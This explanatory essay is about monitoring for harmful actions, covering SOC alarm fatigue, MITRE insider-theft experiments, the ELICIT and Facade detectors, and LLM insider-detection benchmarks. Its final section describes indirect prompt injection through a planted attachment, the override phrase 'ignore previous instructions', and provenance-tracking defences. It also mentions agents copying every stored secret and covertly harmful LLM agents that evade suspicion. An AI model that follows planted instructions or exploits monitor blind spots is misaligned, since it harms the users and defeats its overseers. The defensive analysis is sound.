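Layman and Roden found only weak support for this. The typical participant caught about 85% of the true alarms in both groups. The averages were 78% and 69%, but with 51 people in the analysis the difference was not statistically significant. Median precision fell sharply, from 0.80 to 0.33, but most of the drop comes from the base rate. An analyst with unchanged judgment, who catches 78% of true alarms and wrongly escalates 20% of false ones, would have a precision of 0.80 with the first group's alarms and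 0.39 with the second's. The two groups also classified almost the same share of alarms correctly overall, 75% and 76%.

The experiment lasted about an hour, so it couldn't test the effect of boredom that builds up over months, and 7 true alarms in 50 is far more than most security teams see. Layman and Roden point to an earlier experiment by Sawyer and Hancock, in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails as those emails became rarer. The effect appeared only when 99% of the emails were harmless. In the worked example 99.9% of alarms are false, so Sawyer and Hancock's result is probably more relevant.

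In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees judged 83% of cases correctly but could seldom justify their decisions correctly. If reviewers misjudged 17% of both true and false alarms, they would dismiss one or two of the nine true alarms in the worked example and escalate about 1,700 false ones.

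Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process* (2025), listened to five junior analysts think aloud through 400 investigations. The analysts often made assumptions instead of checking all the relevant evidence. This matters for alarms on AI agents because the deciding fact is often outside the alarm. When the attack was real, a tool that gathered the evidence helped a second group of four analysts find what they needed in fewer steps.

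Interviews describe habituation more vividly than the experiments do. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security staff and interviewed 21. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate of the false positive rate at his own centre. Many of the false alarms were benign triggers, but some came from crude rules. One client sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table", which is also a database command for deleting a table, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The analysts couldn't switch the rule off because they needed it to detect real attacks.

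Alahmadi and colleagues also recount the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target. A new $1.6 million detection system spotted the malware, and a monitoring team in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where staff took no action. Target's security staff had turned off a feature that could have deleted the malware automatically. The researchers say that security teams often do this because, after so many false alarms, they don't trust software to act alone. They suggest that similar scepticism may explain why the Minneapolis staff ignored the alarm, but they have no direct evidence of this.

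Security teams can also reduce false alarms by adding exceptions to their rules. Sophos did this with a rule more than five years old, which fired on an unusual way of formatting commands that intruders used and that AI agents now use too. Each exception may be sensible, but they accumulate. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traced nine years of changes to a large public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exceptions were still in force after three years.

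Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exceptions last because people review a rule when it fires too often. An exception stops the rule from firing, so nothing prompts anyone to look at the exception again. Exceptions lasted just as long on rules that were the only protection against a given technique. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran also estimate that an ordinary program could qualify for 64.1% of the exceptions based on file locations by using the right name. The study covers a shared public collection of rules, and companies may manage their own copies more carefully.

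Exceptions for AI agents carry a further risk. A rule that exempts everything a known coding agent does will also exempt what it does when following a planted instruction, since the agent is the same program in both cases.

Better rules can avoid some of this trade-off. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network detection rules, found that analysts had much more unnecessary work when rules relied on indirect signs of an attack, repeated the same alarm without limit, or did not separate successful attacks from failed ones. The researchers cut the workload at one security centre by applying better design principles, without reducing coverage. But broad rules also caused more work, and people write them in the hope of catching more attacks.

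### Alarms that are right to fire

So far, any alarm on benign work has counted as false. But some of these alarms are arguably correct, because the action is dangerous whoever performs it. Sophos says "the rule is right to fire" in the browser case, even though the agent was almost certainly helping its user. Once a program has decrypted saved logins, they can leak through a mistake or through other software on the computer.

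Several of Fishbein's "genuine risk" cases fit this description. One agent copied every secret in a Mac's password store into a temporary file to get a single access token. Another opened a connection that made a developer's laptop reachable from the public internet. Nobody meant harm in either case, but a security team would want to know about both.

The precision of Intezer's AI-related alarms was 0.02% if only attacks count as true alarms. If genuine risks count too, it was about 5.8%, nearly 300 times higher. Most were still false alarms, but a team that finds about six problems worth fixing in every 100 alarms has much more reason to keep reading them.

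Elastic, another security software vendor, also argues for keeping alarms on when a trusted agent sets them off. In July 2026 it examined a Mac on which a Claude Code session had sent login details to a temporary web address, made a local program reachable from the internet, and set the connection to restart automatically. A developer might do all this to manage a private dashboard remotely, or an intruder might do it to keep a way in, and Elastic could not tell from its records which explanation was right. It recommends that analysts write down both explanations and not close such alarms just because a known agent was involved.

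The Hacker News concludes from the Sophos data that companies can usually narrow the rules triggered by oddly formatted commands or repeated downloads, for example by considering which agent is acting and whether the download comes from a reputable site. It advises leaving rules about stored credentials unchanged, because an agent doesn't need access to every password its user has saved. An automatic block is also less of a burden than an alarm that someone has to read. When Sophos stopped Codex from downloading Python, the user lost a little time but could still get the installer another way.

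This reply works best for actions that a company can do without. If the company forbids its agents to decrypt browser logins, it no longer matters much whether a given attempt was innocent. The support agent's job, however, includes exporting customer records. An alarm on every export would be "right to fire" because every export carries some risk, but the company would still have to work out which exports were thefts.

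## Do people with harmful intent behave differently on the same task?

Even if a monitor can't tell the thief from the manager by the two Northfield log lines, it might be able to by the work that led up to them. A thief may search more widely than an honest colleague, or take more than the job needs. A monitor could use any such habit that is more common among thieves than among honest people doing the same work.

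Files on past cases seldom reveal how people with harmful intent behave differently, because they don't show how often everyone else does the same things. MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for government, explains this problem in *Our Approach*. Dozens of case files might show that insiders who turned on their employers drank heavily, but many people who never steal anything also drink heavily. The files therefore supply only half of a likelihood ratio. In an example close to Northfield, MITRE adds that employees who send data to a competitor behave much like employees who send data to clients, so employers who rely on such signs are overwhelmed by false positives.

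Good case files are also scarce. In their *Guest Editors' Introduction* to a journal issue on insiders, Pfleeger and Stolfo (2009) point out that companies are reluctant to describe their incidents for fear of harming their reputation.

Comparing thieves with ordinary employees would supply the missing half of the ratio, but the two groups may also differ in job, seniority and current project, and any of these could explain a difference in the logs. MITRE addressed this by giving everyone the same task and varying the reason for doing it. If the reasons are assigned at random, the other differences even out on average, so any gap too large to be luck must come from the assigned reason.

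### Sixty-one employees and one research task

*Human Behavior, Insider Threat, and Awareness* (Caputo, Stephens and colleagues, 2009) describes the first of these experiments, which MITRE elsewhere dates to 2008. The experiment grew out of MITRE's work on ELICIT, a prototype system for detecting insiders, according to *Detecting Insider Theft of Trade Secrets* (Caputo, Maloof and Stephens, 2009).

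The researchers recruited 61 of MITRE's own employees through advertisements and word of mouth. They sampled by length of job experience so that administrative, technical and managerial staff all took part. They randomly assigned each person to a benign or a malicious role.

The researchers also had to hide the purpose of the study. They could ask some participants to play a thief, but asking the others not to steal would have revealed the purpose. They therefore told everyone that the study was testing software against keystroke logging, which also gave participants a reason to consent to monitoring. The person who ran the sessions did not know the hypotheses either.

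| | Benign role | Malicious role |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | Hard financial times | Hard financial times |
| Task | Find information on a given subject | The same |
| Who wants the information | A high-profile team at the same employer | A new employer |
| Reward | Promotion and a rise for exceptional work | A better-paid job |
| Time allowed | 10 hours over 7 days | 10 hours over 7 days |
| Average amount handed in | 69 MB | 375 MB |

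Each participant worked on a study laptop that recorded activity on the machine and the network, and handed in their findings on a CD. People in the malicious role ran more searches and downloaded as many documents on the subject as they could find. They tended to keep whole documents and hand over most of them. People in the benign role collected less and spent time organising and condensing what they had.

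Caputo and colleagues report that the malicious group handed in more than five times as much as the benign group. They also report that the malicious group showed signs of trying to evade the monitoring, while the benign group showed no significant signs of this. They give figures only for the difference in the amount handed in.

### Collecting the data, then sending it

In 2018 MITRE ran a larger version with 150 employees, who searched for and collected sensitive information on a live corporate network. They worked on site and did not send the information anywhere. MITRE's *Malicious Insiders' Information Search and Collection Indicators from UAM* reports "statistically significant" indicators from user activity monitoring, software that records what employees do on their computers. MITRE doesn't say how large the differences between groups were, and its public summaries don't explain how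 it recruited the participants or divided them into groups.

The 2021 experiment added the step that the Northfield log shows. MITRE's *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) describes how another 150 employees, all working remotely because of the pandemic, searched for internal information, collected it and sent it out of the company. MITRE ran the study with DTEX, which sells insider-monitoring software, and an Australian industry centre sponsored it, according to DTEX (2022).

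One group had a benign scenario, in which sending the information was part of an everyday job supporting a government customer. A second group had a malicious scenario that was nearly identical, except that the recipient was a competitor. A third group also had the malicious scenario, but its members were experts in attacking and defending computer systems. Researchers can't randomly assign expertise, so any difference between the two malicious groups could come from something else about people who work in security.

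MITRE recorded more than 10 terabytes of data on participants' use of applications, files, email, messaging, printers, web browsers and much else during the week of the task and the weeks before and after it. Researchers also interviewed participants about what they had done and why.

The useful differences were in how people searched for and collected information. MITRE says it found many such indicators, some of them in combination, but it has not published a list or any measure of how well each works.

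Sending was much less revealing. Participants used 24 methods to get data out, many of which broke no rule. Many of the methods showed up in the logs, but it was hard to tell malicious use from ordinary use, according to MITRE's *Data-Driven Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024). MITRE's *Identifying and Reverse Engineering Data-Driven Cyber Risk Indicators* adds that the rest of the workforce used some of them every day for legitimate work. In 2026 MITRE was still analysing which traces of sending, if any, make good indicators. It advises employers to concentrate on what happens before the data leaves. For Northfield, the searches before 14:02 therefore probably matter more than the export itself.

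Several popular signals did poorly. MITRE advises against treating work at odd hours as a warning sign unless it is extreme. It also found that anomaly detection, which looks for departures from normal behaviour, did not help. One likely reason is that the honest participants also had an unusual assignment that week, so they would have departed from their routine too.

In 2023 MITRE combined the 2018 and 2021 data, because the two tasks were the same up to the point of sending. The combined set covered 8,626 different computer activities. Most indicators worked for both on-site and remote staff. Most also depended on data from the employee's own computer, which a network-only monitor would not have.

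MITRE also tested whether the order of activities mattered. It generated 5,957,005 sequences and found only 13 that might help identify malicious participants. It advises looking for risky activities that occur together, in any order.

This result weakens a claim made in 2022, when MITRE and DTEX announced their partnership. DTEX's co-founder Mohan Koo said the research had found indicators and sequences that "appear in nearly every insider threat event." Few sequences held up under the later analysis, and the claim doesn't account for how often the same signs appear in honest work.

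### Was the difference really due to intent?

Caputo and colleagues' claim that their two scenarios are "completely balanced" apart from intention seems too strong. The benign role offered a promotion for exceptional work on a team, which gave participants a reason to produce a polished summary. The malicious role called for inside information to take to a new employer, who might well prefer the original documents. The 375 MB could therefore reflect what each recipient wanted more than whether the participant was stealing. An honest employee asked to give an auditor every document on a contract would probably also hand over whole files, and a thief whose buyer wanted a single price would take very little.

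The 2021 scenarios look more alike, since both ended with sending information to an outside organisation. But according to its summary, MITRE asked employees not to get caught, and it is unclear whether this applied to the benign group. If only the malicious groups were told this, some of the differences may come from the instruction to hide rather than the intention to harm. Real thieves usually want to hide too, so this matters less for detecting them than for explaining why they behave differently.

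Another problem is that all the participants were acting. Those in the malicious role had their employer's permission and faced no risk of dismissal or prosecution, and they may have done what they imagined a thief would do. Caputo and colleagues found that getting people to absorb their roles took a lot of effort and repetition, although most were fully engaged in the end. A real thief may also have had months to plan, and may steal files they already use every day, without needing to search. It is hard to say which way this biases the results, since fear of prison could make real thieves more careful than the actors or more erratic.

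The first experiment was also less realistic because it used a study laptop. Employees would not allow monitoring software on their own machines, so the researchers could not see how people mix a task like this with their normal work. The later experiments took place on a live network, which should have reduced this problem.

The number of comparisons is also a concern. If intent had no effect on any of the 8,626 activities, and MITRE tested each at the usual 5% level, about 430 would look significant by chance. For the sequences, about six would look significant by chance even at a threshold of one in a million, so some of the 13 may be false positives. MITRE's summary doesn't give the thresholds it used. The best protection is to find an indicator in one experiment and confirm it in another. Most indicators worked in both the 2018 and 2021 settings, which is encouraging, but MITRE doesn't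 say whether it chose them before or after it combined the data.

People told to steal information probably collect it differently from people told to use it for their jobs. Three experiments by one organisation support this. The size of the difference among real thieves is much less certain.

### From group averages to one employee

A monitor has to judge one person at a time, but none of MITRE's public reports on these experiments gives a detection rate or a false-positive rate for individuals. MITRE's *Media & Publications* says that the team leaves most of its research unpublished, partly because its sponsors' work is sensitive and partly to avoid helping adversaries. Those are reasonable grounds for secrecy, and the team does share its indicators free of charge with people who run insider-risk programmes. But without the two rates, outsiders cannot calculate a likelihood ratio.

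The 2009 averages do allow a rough calculation. A standard CD holds about 700 MB. Suppose that everyone used a single disc, and consider a rule that flags anyone who hands in more than some cut-off. For each cut-off, subtract the share of benign participants flagged from the share of malicious ones flagged. Averaged over all cut-offs from 0 to 700 MB, this gap has to equal the difference between the two group averages divided by 700:

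```
(375 − 69) / 700 ≈ 0.44
```

At least one cut-off must do as well as this average, so its detection rate must be at least 44 percentage points above its false-positive rate. That is a substantial difference for one crude measure. But the averages don't show whether the cut-off flags 44% of the malicious group and none of the benign group, or all of the malicious group and 56% of the benign group.

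A statistically significant difference between groups can still be too small to identify malicious individuals reliably. Suppose malicious participants score one standard deviation higher than benign ones on some indicator, and both groups' scores follow a bell curve. With 30 people in each group, a difference that large would arise by chance in fewer than 1 experiment in 1,000. Yet a cut-off that flags 1% of benign participants would catch only about 9% of malicious ones.

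Experiments of this size are too small to establish that a rule has a low false-positive rate. If a rule flagged none of 50 honest participants, its true false-positive rate could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence. Employers need to know whether the rate is nearer 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. MITRE (2026) plans guidance on setting thresholds, partly to reduce false positives.

### What carries over to AI agents

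Some of the differences between MITRE's groups may come from human psychology, such as nervousness or guilt, which there is no reason to expect in an AI agent. Even among people, results for one kind of actor may not apply to another. MITRE warns that outsiders who use stolen accounts do not behave like real employees, and an AI agent differs from an employee far more than those outsiders do.

Other differences probably come from the person's goal. Someone who wants to pass documents on has no need to understand them, so it makes sense to take everything without summarising it. An agent with an aim of its own, as in the fourth explanation of the Northfield export, might do the same. But software can read a thousand files as easily as ten, so honest agents may also collect in bulk, which would make bulk collection weaker evidence against an agent than against a person.

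The dishonest support employee is a harder case. The useful differences MITRE found were in searching and collecting, which employees now hand over to agents. An agent does the same searches for anyone who types the same request, so any trace of the thief's intent has to come from the thief's own behaviour, such as earlier requests or what happens to the file afterwards. Looking for bad intent also can't catch the mistyped address, because that is an honest mistake.

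Many of the measurements also have no counterpart for AI agents. MITRE's sensors recorded clipboard use, printing and open windows, but an agent that works only through tool calls may use none of these.

No published experiment appears to have repeated MITRE's design with AI agents, giving them one task with either a benign or a harmful aim and comparing what they did. A few come close:

- Ferrel (2026), in *HBEE*, simulated an office of 100 language-model agents that exchanged chat messages, and found that the others suspected an agent with a covert harmful aim less than a randomly chosen innocent one.
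- Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, put covertly harmful agents into teams built from a single model, and report that questionnaires based on a human personality test, combined with monitoring of the agents' behaviour, helped to identify them.
- *Chimera* (2025) uses agents to simulate a company's staff, but its insiders pursue an attack on top of their routine duties, so their task is not the same as their colleagues'.

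*AgentBoundary* (2026) pairs harmful tasks with nearly identical safe ones, so it varies the task rather than the agent's aim. MITRE lists how to monitor "AI Employees" as a question for future research.

The experiment would be much easier to run on agents than on people. A researcher could give the same agent the same task thousands of times and change only the sentence that states its aim. With enough runs, the researcher could measure even very low false-positive rates. Showing with 95% confidence that a rule's false-positive rate is below 9 in a million, the figure from the earlier example of a million sessions a day, would take about 333,000 benign runs with no false alarms. That many runs would be impossible with employees but may be affordable for short agent tasks.

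A model instructed to steal would still be playing a role, much as MITRE's volunteers were, and may behave differently from a model that acquired a harmful aim in training. The instruction would be a fair imitation of a user who openly tells the agent to steal, but not of one who hides the purpose of the request.

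## How well do insider-threat detectors work in real organisations?

Two of the best-documented insider-threat detectors are ELICIT, the MITRE prototype that led to the experiments on employees, and Facade, which Google has used since 2018. Researchers tested each by hiding staged thefts in the everyday activity of a real organisation. Both did far better than chance, largely because they compared what people opened with what their jobs involved. But both missed some thefts, and most of the people they flagged were innocent.

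### Known attacks and unusual behaviour

Detectors traditionally work in one of two ways. Misuse detection matches activity against patterns from known attacks, such as a command that intruders often run. Anomaly detection compares activity with a profile of what is normal for a person or group. Anomaly detection did not help in MITRE's 2021 experiment.

Misuse detection works best on attacks that the rule writers anticipated. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large technology company and tuned a set of rules on 16 types of attack. The rules found 85% of those attacks, but only 22% of attacks from ten types that Canale wrote afterwards. Misuse of permitted actions is even harder to detect, because a rule may have only the action itself to match, and the thief and the manager took the same action when they exported data to Northfield.

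Anomaly detection needs no list of past attacks, but people behave unusually for many innocent reasons, such as changing projects, covering for colleagues or working late in a crisis. In Canale's simulation, profiles of normal behaviour found 56% of attacks but raised 317 false alarms a day. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, they found 6.5%. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) adds that each person's normal behaviour shifts over time, so analysts have to keep adjusting the profiles, and that a detector trained at one company rarely works at another.

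An insider can also steal data without behaving unusually. Homoliak, Toffalini and colleagues (2018), in *Insight into Insiders and IT*, describe a common distinction between masqueraders, who use someone else's account, and traitors, who use their own. A masquerader has to imitate the account's owner and will probably get something wrong, but a traitor who has exported customer records every week for years can steal them with one more export that matches their usual behaviour.

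### ELICIT

Maloof and Stephens (2007) designed *elicit* to catch insiders whose actions are permitted but fall outside their duties. Their example is Leandro Aragoncillo, an intelligence analyst whom the FBI accused of searching for and printing classified documents about the Philippines, a subject outside his assignments.

Maloof and Stephens first needed a record of who used what. Sensors on a large organisation's internal network collected traffic for 284 days, and software turned it into more than 91 million events. Each event recorded someone listing, reading, writing, moving, deleting, printing, searching for or emailing something. Initially, 83% of the events had no user attached. The researchers inferred the user for about two-thirds of these from neighbouring events on the same machine. In a sample of 100, their method's results matched the judgements of two network engineers 99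 times.

The researchers then added data on each person's job title, department, projects and floor. They used email traffic, departments and shared projects to work out who normally dealt with whom. ELICIT could therefore compare people with colleagues in the same job or on the same project, as well as with their own past behaviour.

Next, 76 small detectors checked for particular signs. One fired when someone typed any of 13 sensitive words, such as "proprietary", into a search engine. Another fired when someone printed from their office to a printer on a different floor, perhaps to keep the pages from colleagues who would notice the topic. Only about 5% of documents were printed on another floor. Other detectors flagged unusually heavy browsing, or many documents fetched from people outside the user's usual circle.

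Finally, ELICIT combined the alerts into one score per person. Three experts on real insider cases had estimated how likely a malicious insider and an honest employee were to show each of the 76 signs. In effect, ELICIT multiplied the likelihood ratios of the signs that appeared, which assumes that the signs are independent among malicious insiders and among honest employees. This is the same assumption that could fail for missing tickets and new recipients.

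The score is nominally the probability that the person is a malicious insider, and ELICIT flagged anyone above 0.5. The scores can't have been accurate probabilities, because 23 people besides the staged thieves scored above 0.5 on an average working day, and more than 11 of them would have had to be real malicious insiders. The scores make more sense as a ranking, and Maloof and Stephens say they are most interested in a user's rank.

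A red team (staff who play the attackers) tested the system by acting out thefts based on public cases, using their own accounts on the live network. An intermediary inserted these events into the logs and told the researchers which month to search, but not whom to look for. The researchers discarded two of the eight thefts because a wrong setting had routed the traffic around the sensors.

In the other six, the thieves were active on 19 days in total. ELICIT flagged them on 16 of these days, a detection rate of 0.84, and on 12 days the thief had the highest score. Each day it also flagged an average of 23 innocent people out of 1,548 active users, a false-positive rate of 0.015.

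Suppose that one of the 1,548 users is stealing on a given day:

```
true alarms:    1 × 0.84         = 0.84
false alarms:   1,547 × 0.015    ≈ 23
precision:      0.84 / 23.84     ≈ 3.5%
```

About 1 in 28 flagged people would be a thief, compared with 1 in 1,548 among all users. Few organisations have a thief at work every day, so the real proportion among flagged people would probably be lower. Still, a small team can look into 23 people a day, and Maloof and Stephens report that analysts could clear innocent people quickly using the context ELICIT provided. Maloof and Stephens had in mind organisations that guard national secrets and tolerate more false alarms than most.

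The detection rate of 16 days out of 19 is uncertain, partly because only three people carried out all six thefts. ELICIT caught five of the six thefts on at least one day. Even if the six were independent, that result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. ELICIT missed the theft of software from an internal repository, and the researchers had written no detectors for that server.

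Staff in non-technical administrative jobs made up 10% of users but accounted for 39% of ELICIT's false alarms, making them nearly six times as likely as other users to be falsely flagged. Their work involves a lot of activity across many departments, the same pattern ELICIT was designed to flag as possible theft.

### Facade

At a company with 100,000 employees, a detector with ELICIT's false-positive rate would flag about 1,500 innocent people a day. Google is larger than that, so in *Facade*, Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) aimed for a system that would need only ten investigations a day. They also wanted to catch a thief who takes a single valuable document, which a detector that counts documents would miss.

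Facade learns which people normally use which resources. It represents a document, database table or internal website by the people who have used it, weighted by how often. It represents an employee mainly by their peers, such as the people who attend the same meetings, review the same code or have the same manager. Neural networks turn each description into a point in a shared mathematical space. The further apart the two points are, the more suspicious the access. An engineer opening a file that only a distant finance team uses should therefore look much more suspicious than the same engineer opening a plan that close colleagues use.

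Google had too few real attacks to train on, so the researchers made mismatched pairs from ordinary logs. Suppose Alice opened a budget and Bob opened a test report. The training data would contain those two real events and two invented ones, in which Alice opens Bob's report and Bob opens Alice's budget. The networks learn to put real pairs close together and invented pairs far apart. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this method ranks each access by its lift, with the lowest lift the most suspicious:

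```
lift = P(action | this person's context) / P(action)
```

Lift is the probability that someone in this position opens the file, divided by the probability that employees in general do. A rarely used file isn't suspicious in itself, because both probabilities can be equally low. The inverse of lift is a likelihood ratio, but it compares honest work with opening files at random, not with theft. Facade doesn't learn how thieves behave, so it works to the extent that they open files that people in their jobs normally wouldn't.

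Facade reduces false alarms in two further ways. It discards a suspicious access if several people in similar positions did something similar, since they probably shared a business reason. It then groups each person's similar accesses over a week and adds up the highest score from each group, so a hundred nearly identical page loads count about as much as one.

For the test, 15 Google employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal area of work, including unreleased hardware and unpublished AI research. They chose their own methods. Investigators later identified 980 events from the attacks. The model was trained only on logs that ended 90 days before the exercise.

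The detector flagged the most suspicious attack event at a false-positive rate below 3 in a million. Google's logs contain about 10 billion events a year even after simplification, so this rate would produce about 80 false alarms a day. To find events from three of the four groups of targets, analysts would have to read 1 event in 10,000, or about 2,700 a day.

Ranking people instead of events worked better. With ten investigations a day, covering less than 0.01% of the workforce, Facade found 3 or 4 of the 15 attackers, assuming that investigators recognise every attacker they investigate. Over two weeks they would investigate 140 people, so only 2% to 3% of investigations would find an attacker. But picking 140 people at random from 100,000 would find an average of 0.02 attackers, so Facade did at least 140 times better than chance.

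Facade's false-positive rate is therefore much lower than ELICIT's, but so is its detection rate, at 20% to 27%. The two tests used different companies, thieves and units of time, so they don't show which system is better. Some of the gap reflects how many investigations Google chooses to run, and it could catch more attackers by running more. Kantchelian and colleagues also note that detecting one event in an attack can lead investigators to the rest. They report that Facade discovered several serious incidents in its first weeks of use, but they don't say how many.

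The volunteers were told to look outside their normal work, which suited Facade. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that Facade can't detect an employee who misuses sensitive files directly related to their own job, and say that Google has other defences for this.

An insider could also try to make the theft look normal in advance. When the researchers added four copies of the attack events to the training data as if they were innocent, Facade still found some of them. With 256 copies, it did worse than random selection.

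*FACADE High-Precision Insider Threat Detection Using Contrastive Learning* (Kantchelian, Bursztein and Neo, 2025) was presented at Black Hat, a security conference. Google has released the system's core code but not the logs or the trained model, which would reveal confidential facts about its staff and projects. The results are therefore hard for anyone else to check.

### The trouble with synthetic data

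Most researchers have no access to a company's logs. The review *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (2020) reported that no comprehensive real data set was public and that most recent studies used synthetic ones from CERT, a division of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT keeps a database of more than 1,000 real insider cases, but it generated the employees, their daily activity and the attacks in the synthetic data sets by computer.

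One widely used version, r6.2, contains five malicious insiders. The hardest to find carried out 4 malicious actions among about 42,000 in total. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) notes that five people can't support broad claims about a population.

A more serious objection, from Kantchelian and colleagues, is that the innocent employees in the CERT data behave much more predictably than the employees they see at Google, because CERT generated their behaviour by random sampling from assumed probabilities. This makes a thief easier to spot, so a detector's false-positive rate may be far lower on CERT data than at a real company. Even so, published rates are often around 1%, which would already be too high for Google.

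Canale ran similar detectors on CERT data and on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a red team had staged an intrusion:

| Detector | CERT (synthetic) | Los Alamos (real) |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles of normal behaviour | Found 89% of insiders, 291 false alarms a day | Found 37% of attack cases, 32,000 false alarms a day |
| Combined weak signals, weighted by rarity | Found 30% of insiders, 0.9 false alarms a day | Found no attack cases, 3 alarms a day |

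This fits the criticism but doesn't prove it, because the two data sets differ in more than realism. The CERT data cover logins, email, web use, files and devices, while the Los Alamos records cover only logins and contain no information about people's jobs. The Los Alamos attackers also moved from computer to computer like intruders, rather than stealing files they were allowed to read.

Tests on real data can also be misleading. *On fair and realistic performance evaluations for graph-based lateral movement detectors* (2026) found that some researchers had removed certain accounts or login methods from the Los Alamos records before testing. The attackers happened to use one login method, so removing the others discarded many innocent logins and made the detectors look better.

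The ELICIT and Facade tests avoid the main problem with CERT, because only their thefts were artificial. Their false-positive rates come from real people doing real work, so I trust those rates more than their detection rates, which depend on how well a few volunteers imitated thieves.

### Two models with the same score

Newer benchmarks use language models to write the data and to look for the insiders. In *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026), an ordinary program generates every event at a fictional company over 51 days, and a language model writes only the messages and other text. This keeps the records consistent with one another. Ten language models then looked for a disgruntled employee and a malicious one among their innocent colleagues.

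Flynt ranked the models by F1, a common score that combines precision with the detection rate. It is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only when both are high:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)
```

DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B tied. In their final verdicts, both found the two insiders and wrongly accused one innocent person. Precision was two-thirds and the detection rate was 1, which gives an F1 of 0.80. Their earlier steps were very different:

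| | DeepSeek v3.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent staff escalated before any attack began | 1 of 48 (2.1%) | 39 of 48 (81.3%) |
| People sent for full investigation | 3 | 41 |
| F1 of the decision to investigate | 0.80 | 0.093 |
| F1 of the final verdict | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The difference did not show in the final F1 because that score counted only the people whom each model still suspected at the end. Llama had sent nearly everyone for investigation and then cleared all but one of the innocent people. F1 also does not count the innocent people whom a detector correctly leaves alone. The problem did show in the F1 that Flynt calculated for the earlier decision, which is in the table.

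Flynt considers Llama's false-positive rate disqualifying. That is clearly right if people have to investigate each suspect. If a cheap AI model investigates instead, the extra work may matter less, but innocent employees would still lose privacy, because the investigation included reading each suspect's Slack messages. The benchmark is also small, with one simulated company and two scored insiders. DeepSeek's false-positive rate of 2.1% reflects a single wrongly flagged person, and its true rate could be as high as 11%.

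F1 scores also depend heavily on the data. Flynt cites results from *Chimera*, where existing detectors averaged an F1 of 0.99 on CERT data but 0.83 on Chimera's own simulated logs. This suggests that CERT is an easy test, but it doesn't show how well the detectors would work at a real company.

### What a high score means

Knowing people's roles and peers helps investigators decide where to look. In Canale's simulation, withholding the list of who owns which device barely changed the number of attacks found, but it raised one detector's false alarms from 31 to 51 a day. Without the list, the detector treated a person and their laptop as two separate suspects.

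A high score shows that someone's activity is unusual for their job or history, but it doesn't establish bad intent. *ADR* (2026), a paper on a detector for AI agents at a company, reports that 17% of reviewed alerts were correct but the activity was not malicious, mostly because security staff were testing the company's defences.

The innocent person whom DeepSeek and Llama accused is another example. An attacker had tricked him over the phone and then logged in to his account. All ten models connected the call to the login, but eight still treated him as a suspect. The other two, Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6, cleared him because the login came from an unfamiliar type of device while he was working normally on his own device. Newer models may make this mistake less often, but they would still need records of his usual devices.

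A low score doesn't prove innocence either. Van Buren was a police officer who looked up a licence plate, which is ordinary police work. In the Northfield case, the manager and the thief both work in support, where people routinely export customer records, so a detector that compares them with their peers would probably give them similar scores.

Kantchelian and colleagues say that Facade's way of describing people doesn't apply to AI agents, because it relies on meetings, managers and coworkers. An agent that serves a whole department will also have opened almost everything the department uses, so few of its accesses would look unusual. Facade's assumption that several similar accesses have an innocent explanation is riskier for agents, since one planted instruction could mislead many copies of the same agent at once.

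A company could instead compare each access with the job of the user who asked for it. This would require logs that show which request led to which action. ELICIT's designers could usually infer a user missing from the logs from neighbouring events on the same machine, but this would be much less reliable for an agent that handles requests from many people at once.

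## Can the source of an instruction show whether an action is legitimate?

In the Northfield example, the manager typed Dana's address into the request. In the planted-instruction case, the agent copied the same address out of a customer's attachment. The log lines match, but a monitor with a record of where the address came from could allow the manager's export and stop the one prompted by the attachment.

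Security researchers call this kind of planted instruction an indirect prompt injection. According to *Agentic AI Defense* (2026), OWASP, a software security organisation, ranks it first among the risks to language-model applications. One common defence scans incoming text for suspicious phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Another, provenance tracking, labels everything a tool returns as untrusted and forbids untrusted text from triggering sensitive actions such as sending email. Attackers can reword an instruction to get past a scanner, but provenance tracking still labels it untrusted because it comes from the same attachment.

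### Tracing each argument

A provenance graph records how information moved through an agent's work. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, describe its nodes as pieces of information, such as requests and documents, and steps, such as tool calls. The edges record how these relate. To build one, a monitor adds a node for each tool call and links every argument to its source. For the manager's export, the links are:

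```
manager's request (trusted)     → export_records: table, rows
result of export_records        → send_file: file
manager's request (trusted)     → send_file: to
```

For the export that began with the attachment, they are:

```
attachment (untrusted)          → export_records: table, rows
result of export_records        → send_file: file
attachment (untrusted)          → send_file: to
```

The labels have to stay attached to the data. If the agent copies Dana's address from the attachment into its notes and later reads it from there, the address still came from an outsider. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes each derived value inherit the labels of every input used to produce it.

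This is harder with a language model than with an ordinary program. The model draws on everything it has read when it writes a tool call, and its output doesn't show which words produced which argument. A monitor can look for the same value in earlier text, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that this misses values the model has paraphrased, translated or split up. An edge also shows only where a value came from, not what prompted the agent to use it. Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction between information that influences a decision and information that justifies it.

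### Agent-Sentry

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that learns what an agent's legitimate work looks like and compares new actions with it. The monitor sorts tools into three kinds. Some read data that the company controls, such as a contact list. Others read text that outsiders can write, such as incoming email. The third kind changes something, for example by sending a message or deleting a file. The monitor checks only actions that use this third kind of tool.

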